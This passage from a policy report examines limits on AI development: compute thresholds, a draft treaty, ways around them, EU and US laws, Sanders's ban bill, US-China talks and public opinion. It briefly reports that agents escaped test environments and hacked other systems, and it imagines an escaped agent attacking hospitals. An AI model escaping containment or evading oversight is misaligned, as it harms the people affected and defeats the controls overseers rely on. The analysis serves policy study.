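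Every company would also receive the reward, including those that had done nothing to earn it. Suppose one company spends $500 million on tools that help people enough to raise the common limit, and the higher limit is worth $300 million to each of five companies. Together they gain $1.5 billion, but the company that built the tools loses $200 million unless it earns the money back from customers. Each company would rather another paid for the tools, so they would need a further agreement to share the cost.

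## National limits and international agreements

An agreement among companies covers only those that join, and any of them can leave. A government can impose a limit on every group in its territory, and a treaty can extend the limit to other countries. Both kinds of limit have to be set on something officials can measure. Most proposals use compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train or run a model.

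### Why laws count compute

Engineers estimate the compute in a training run with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A regulator can calculate this number from a company's plans before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

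Large training runs also need equipment that is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about 290,000 of these chips 100 days and draw around 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. It would take fewer of the newer chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, so officials could track chips from the factory to the data centre. Aguirre thinks this concentrated supply chain makes enforcement feasible.

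The cost also limits how many groups officials have to watch, which lowers the chance that at least one will not comply.

### Aguirre's caps and a draft treaty

Aguirre proposes that companies first measure the compute they use in a standard way and report it, while engineers develop technical methods of checking the totals. Governments would then cap training at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so that no system became too powerful, and cap the speed at which a system runs at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which is roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Security features in the chips, like those in modern phones, would help enforce the caps.

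A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a training limit a thousand times lower. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main rules:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The coalition would have to approve and monitor any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and smaller runs would need no permission.
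- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities.
- Members would prohibit research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.
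- Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could go further to disrupt a project that was heading towards superintelligence.

The 16-chip limit makes secret training slow. At 40 per cent of their full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They could reach 10<sup>22</sup> in 18 days, so the coalition could not be sure of catching every run that needed its approval.

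Scher and colleagues set the training limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were trained with about four and five times as much compute as the limit allows. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a years-long record of making AI safe and governments had dealt with problems such as misuse.

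They acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, cost the industry money and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. A government could also abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This argument depends on superintelligence being feasible fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is 50 years away would see a large increase in surveillance for little benefit.

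### Where compute limits leak

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year:

operations needed after *t* years = operations needed now ÷ 3<sup>*t*</sup>

At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today would need only 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years. Anyone could then stay within the draft treaty's limit while building a system that would take enough computation today to reach Aguirre's limit. In five years, the 16 private chips could take about a week to train a model that would take them five years now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

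This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. They wrote this before agents did much of the research at frontier companies. A small team with many agents may now be able to do work that once took a large team, and small teams are easier to hide.

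A limit on training also does not cover the compute that a model uses when it works on a problem. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts. An owner who can check the answers has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one correct answer in 300 independent attempts, without further training. Aguirre's cap on operation would restrict this, but an owner could divide the attempts among several systems that each stay below the cap.

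Another way around the limit is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Training an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens of a rival's answers takes about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, well below even the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

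The limit on training does not constrain users of open-weight models, because they do not have to train anything. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a private owner could run such a model and turn it into an agent without exceeding the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips.

### Compute and autonomy

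None of these limits on training separates assistive from autonomous AI. A medical adviser that only answers doctors' questions might take 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and the draft treaty would ban it. A much smaller model that breaks into computers without supervision would be legal to train. The draft makes an exception for specialised systems, not for assistive ones, and specialised systems can be autonomous, as self-driving cars are.

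The draft would also leave today's agents running. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on training are not enough once a model can substantially automate AI research, and that controls on the use of models would be more intrusive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models have reached this point or are close to it. A treaty that froze training at the end of 2026 would therefore need rules on what people may do with existing models, and those rules could favour assistants.

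Aguirre combines his caps with rules that do depend on autonomy. These rules would become stricter as a system had more of his three properties. Applying the caps takes only a calculation, but somebody would have to judge whether a system was autonomous enough for a stricter tier.

Legislators have already made that kind of judgement in particular fields. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. Illinois prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work. The California and Illinois laws come close to requiring assistive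 AI.

These laws work because each covers a decision that already required a qualified person. But that person may approve whatever the software recommends. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a German credit-scoring company argued that it only supplied scores, while banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing the score could itself count as the decision if the bank relied on it heavily. This suggests that courts can look beyond a person's formal approval, but they need evidence of how people use the system, and a case can take years.

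A general law against autonomy would be much harder to write, since it would have to cover agents that book holidays, trading programs and robot vacuum cleaners. A country could instead pass many laws like those in California and Illinois. These laws would create steady demand for AI assistants in medicine, insurance and other regulated work, but they would not affect a company that used a superintelligence only for its own research.

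### The law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act is the most powerful law now in force on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also place a smaller model in this category based on several criteria, including its autonomy and the tools it can use, so autonomy can bring extra duties.

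Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with $50 billion in revenue would face a fine of at most $1.5 billion, which would not deter a violation worth $2 billion even if the company were sure to be caught. The power to block sales in Europe is therefore the more serious threat.

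On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Act does not cover a dangerous model that a company never releases.

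California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers of such models must report critical safety incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI spent about that much every 15 minutes in 2025. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. These laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation.

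The table puts the thresholds side by side.

| Training compute above | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Draft treaty | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Draft treaty | Ban |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | Provider must assess and reduce serious risks |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | California law | Largest developers must publish a safety plan |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Aguirre's proposal | Ban |

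The model with 100 billion parameters, at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would be illegal under the draft treaty but would fall below all the other thresholds. The laws in force require companies to manage and disclose risks, but none caps what a company may build.

### Sanders's proposed ban

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines the banned systems by ability instead of compute. The ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

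The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions.

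A definition based on ability avoids the loopholes in a compute limit, because a training method that needs less compute would not make a banned system legal. But the wording is very broad. A prosecutor could argue that the leading models of late 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, and almost any language model can deceive someone if a user tells it to. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are unclear about what they forbid. The definition also covers an adviser that only answers questions, if it is capable enough, so the bill would restrict capability more than autonomy.

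*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a member of OpenAI's safety staff and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Endorsing the bill is a bigger commitment than signing a statement about pacing, since it would stop some of their employers' work. The bill was still unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and many of the Democrats who take over in January may prefer a milder law.

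Sanders had already tried to limit computing itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a draft bill from March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium would be simple to enforce because data centres are hard to conceal. But it would make computing scarcer for both assistants and agents, and companies might give the available chips to whichever earned more.

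Campaigners want similar bans elsewhere. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that British lawmakers have tried to ban superintelligent AI and that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people object to an American pause without an international agreement. Their objection has some support, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect without them.

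### Whether states could check each other

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that states could agree not to build superintelligence, partly because such a project would be easy to tell from civilian AI. The size of a frontier training run supports this, since satellites can photograph a data centre that draws 400 megawatts. Spies may also notice if a country's best researchers stop publishing and move to a guarded site.

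But the same data centre can serve customers or train a superintelligence, using identical chips. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure enrichment, because power stations usually run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons need about 90 per cent. The leading AI companies also fund their research by selling its results, so they could reach superintelligence entirely through products that look civilian. Katzke and Futerman's claim is therefore more convincing for a separate government project than for a company that gradually improves its agents.

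A strict limit can be harder to verify than a loose one. Suppose a company runs a permitted data centre with 100,000 H100s and secretly diverts a tenth of them to training. It would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days, and inspectors might well miss so short a diversion. Reaching Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> would take the same chips eight years, or the whole data centre about 290 days, and inspectors could hardly miss that.

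Scher and colleagues want inspectors to stay at data centres until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors near machines that hold military and commercial secrets. If Katzke and Futerman are right that each side needs only modest confidence in the other, the checks do not have to be perfect.

### China's strategy and its chips

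China's official AI policy emphasizes applications more than building superintelligence, although American supporters of a race to superintelligence usually assume that China is racing too. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet published in August 2025, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government, and sets no date for building a superintelligence. Xi Jinping has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control.

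A focus on applications can include more than assistants. The same plan aims for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than their government has announced. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The published plans are evidence of the government's priorities, but they don't prove restraint, because China's leaders could change their policy or support a secret project.

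China also has less computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated on 6 November that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and a Chinese company could spread its work over several data centres.

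US policy is meant to preserve the gap. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy and that China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies renting chips in other countries. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in December that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial traffic for one of its models, though serving users is less demanding than training a frontier model.

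As in the race model, the gap could give the United States time to be careful, but it also makes a treaty harder to negotiate. Under an equal cap on compute, the United States would give up a large advantage and China would give up much less. China may also see chip controls as an attempt to keep it behind permanently. A deal could include some relief from those controls, which would give China a reason to accept inspections.

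### The incident hotline and a rule about weapons

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September to begin regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House uses that name only because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The Chinese version of the announcement calls them the AI dialogue. Neither government has promised to limit superintelligence in the researchers' sense of the word.

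Bessent said before the November meeting in Shenzhen that the United States and China would share testing methods and be able to warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, for example, a prompt warning might persuade China that it was an accident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

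The Cold War gives some reason for hope. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and, less than two months later, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had been negotiating the treaty since 1958, and it covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Much of what an AI treaty would have to ban would also be hard to detect from a distance.

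In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In Bessent's words, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is one of the few international commitments about autonomy itself, and it shows that rivals can agree to keep humans involved in a decision. Agreement may have been easier because neither leader wants a machine to start a war for him. The commitment has no published means of verification, and a country could remove the human step by changing its software.

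The leaders still disagree on the broader question. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September, Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes this will act as if he is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the real payoffs are different. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

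### Paris, Manchester and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to build wider agreements. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

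Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate an international AI agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The proposed measures would include ensuring that people can intervene, reporting incidents and carrying out independent safety checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government will seek the compact before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament.

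On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The appeal is not binding.

| Initiative | What it asks for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Some outside testing, shared alerts | Signed, but not by the US, China, Google or Meta |
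| Manchester Compact | Human intervention, incident reports, independent checks | A British proposal for 2027 |
| Guterres's appeal | A global framework with independent oversight | No text yet |

The Paris Call lacks the two countries whose restraint matters most, the United States and China, and two of the most important companies. Both countries belong to the G20, so Britain's plan could reach further, but the G20 works by consensus and Trump could block it. According to Forkast, all G20 members endorsed principles in September, under the American presidency, that advise against creating new regulators for AI. Britain would have a year to persuade them to change their position substantially.

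The Manchester Compact's emphasis on human control could favour assistive AI if the final text required a person to approve important actions. The effect would be much weaker if the text required only that someone be able to switch a system off, since a company could meet that requirement by adding an off switch to a fully autonomous agent.

### Public opinion

Governments may do more if voters insist. In an October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC found that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent thought too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In one, by Quinnipiac, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned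 that future AI could threaten human survival.

These figures suggest that a politician could support limits without losing many votes. It is less clear whether opposing limits would lose any, because people can worry about AI and still vote on prices or health care. The polls are also mainly about speed and danger, so they don't show whether a voter who thinks AI is moving too fast would accept slower development of the same agents or would prefer assistants that leave decisions to people. Aguirre believes that most of the public wants useful tools, not AI that replaces people, and the survey of US workers partly supports him.

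Public pressure is also uneven across the world. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited. Even if people in China shared Americans' worries, they could not vote out a government that ignored those worries. Public opinion may therefore push the United States towards limits sooner than China, which would give Americans who fear falling behind a stronger argument against the limits.
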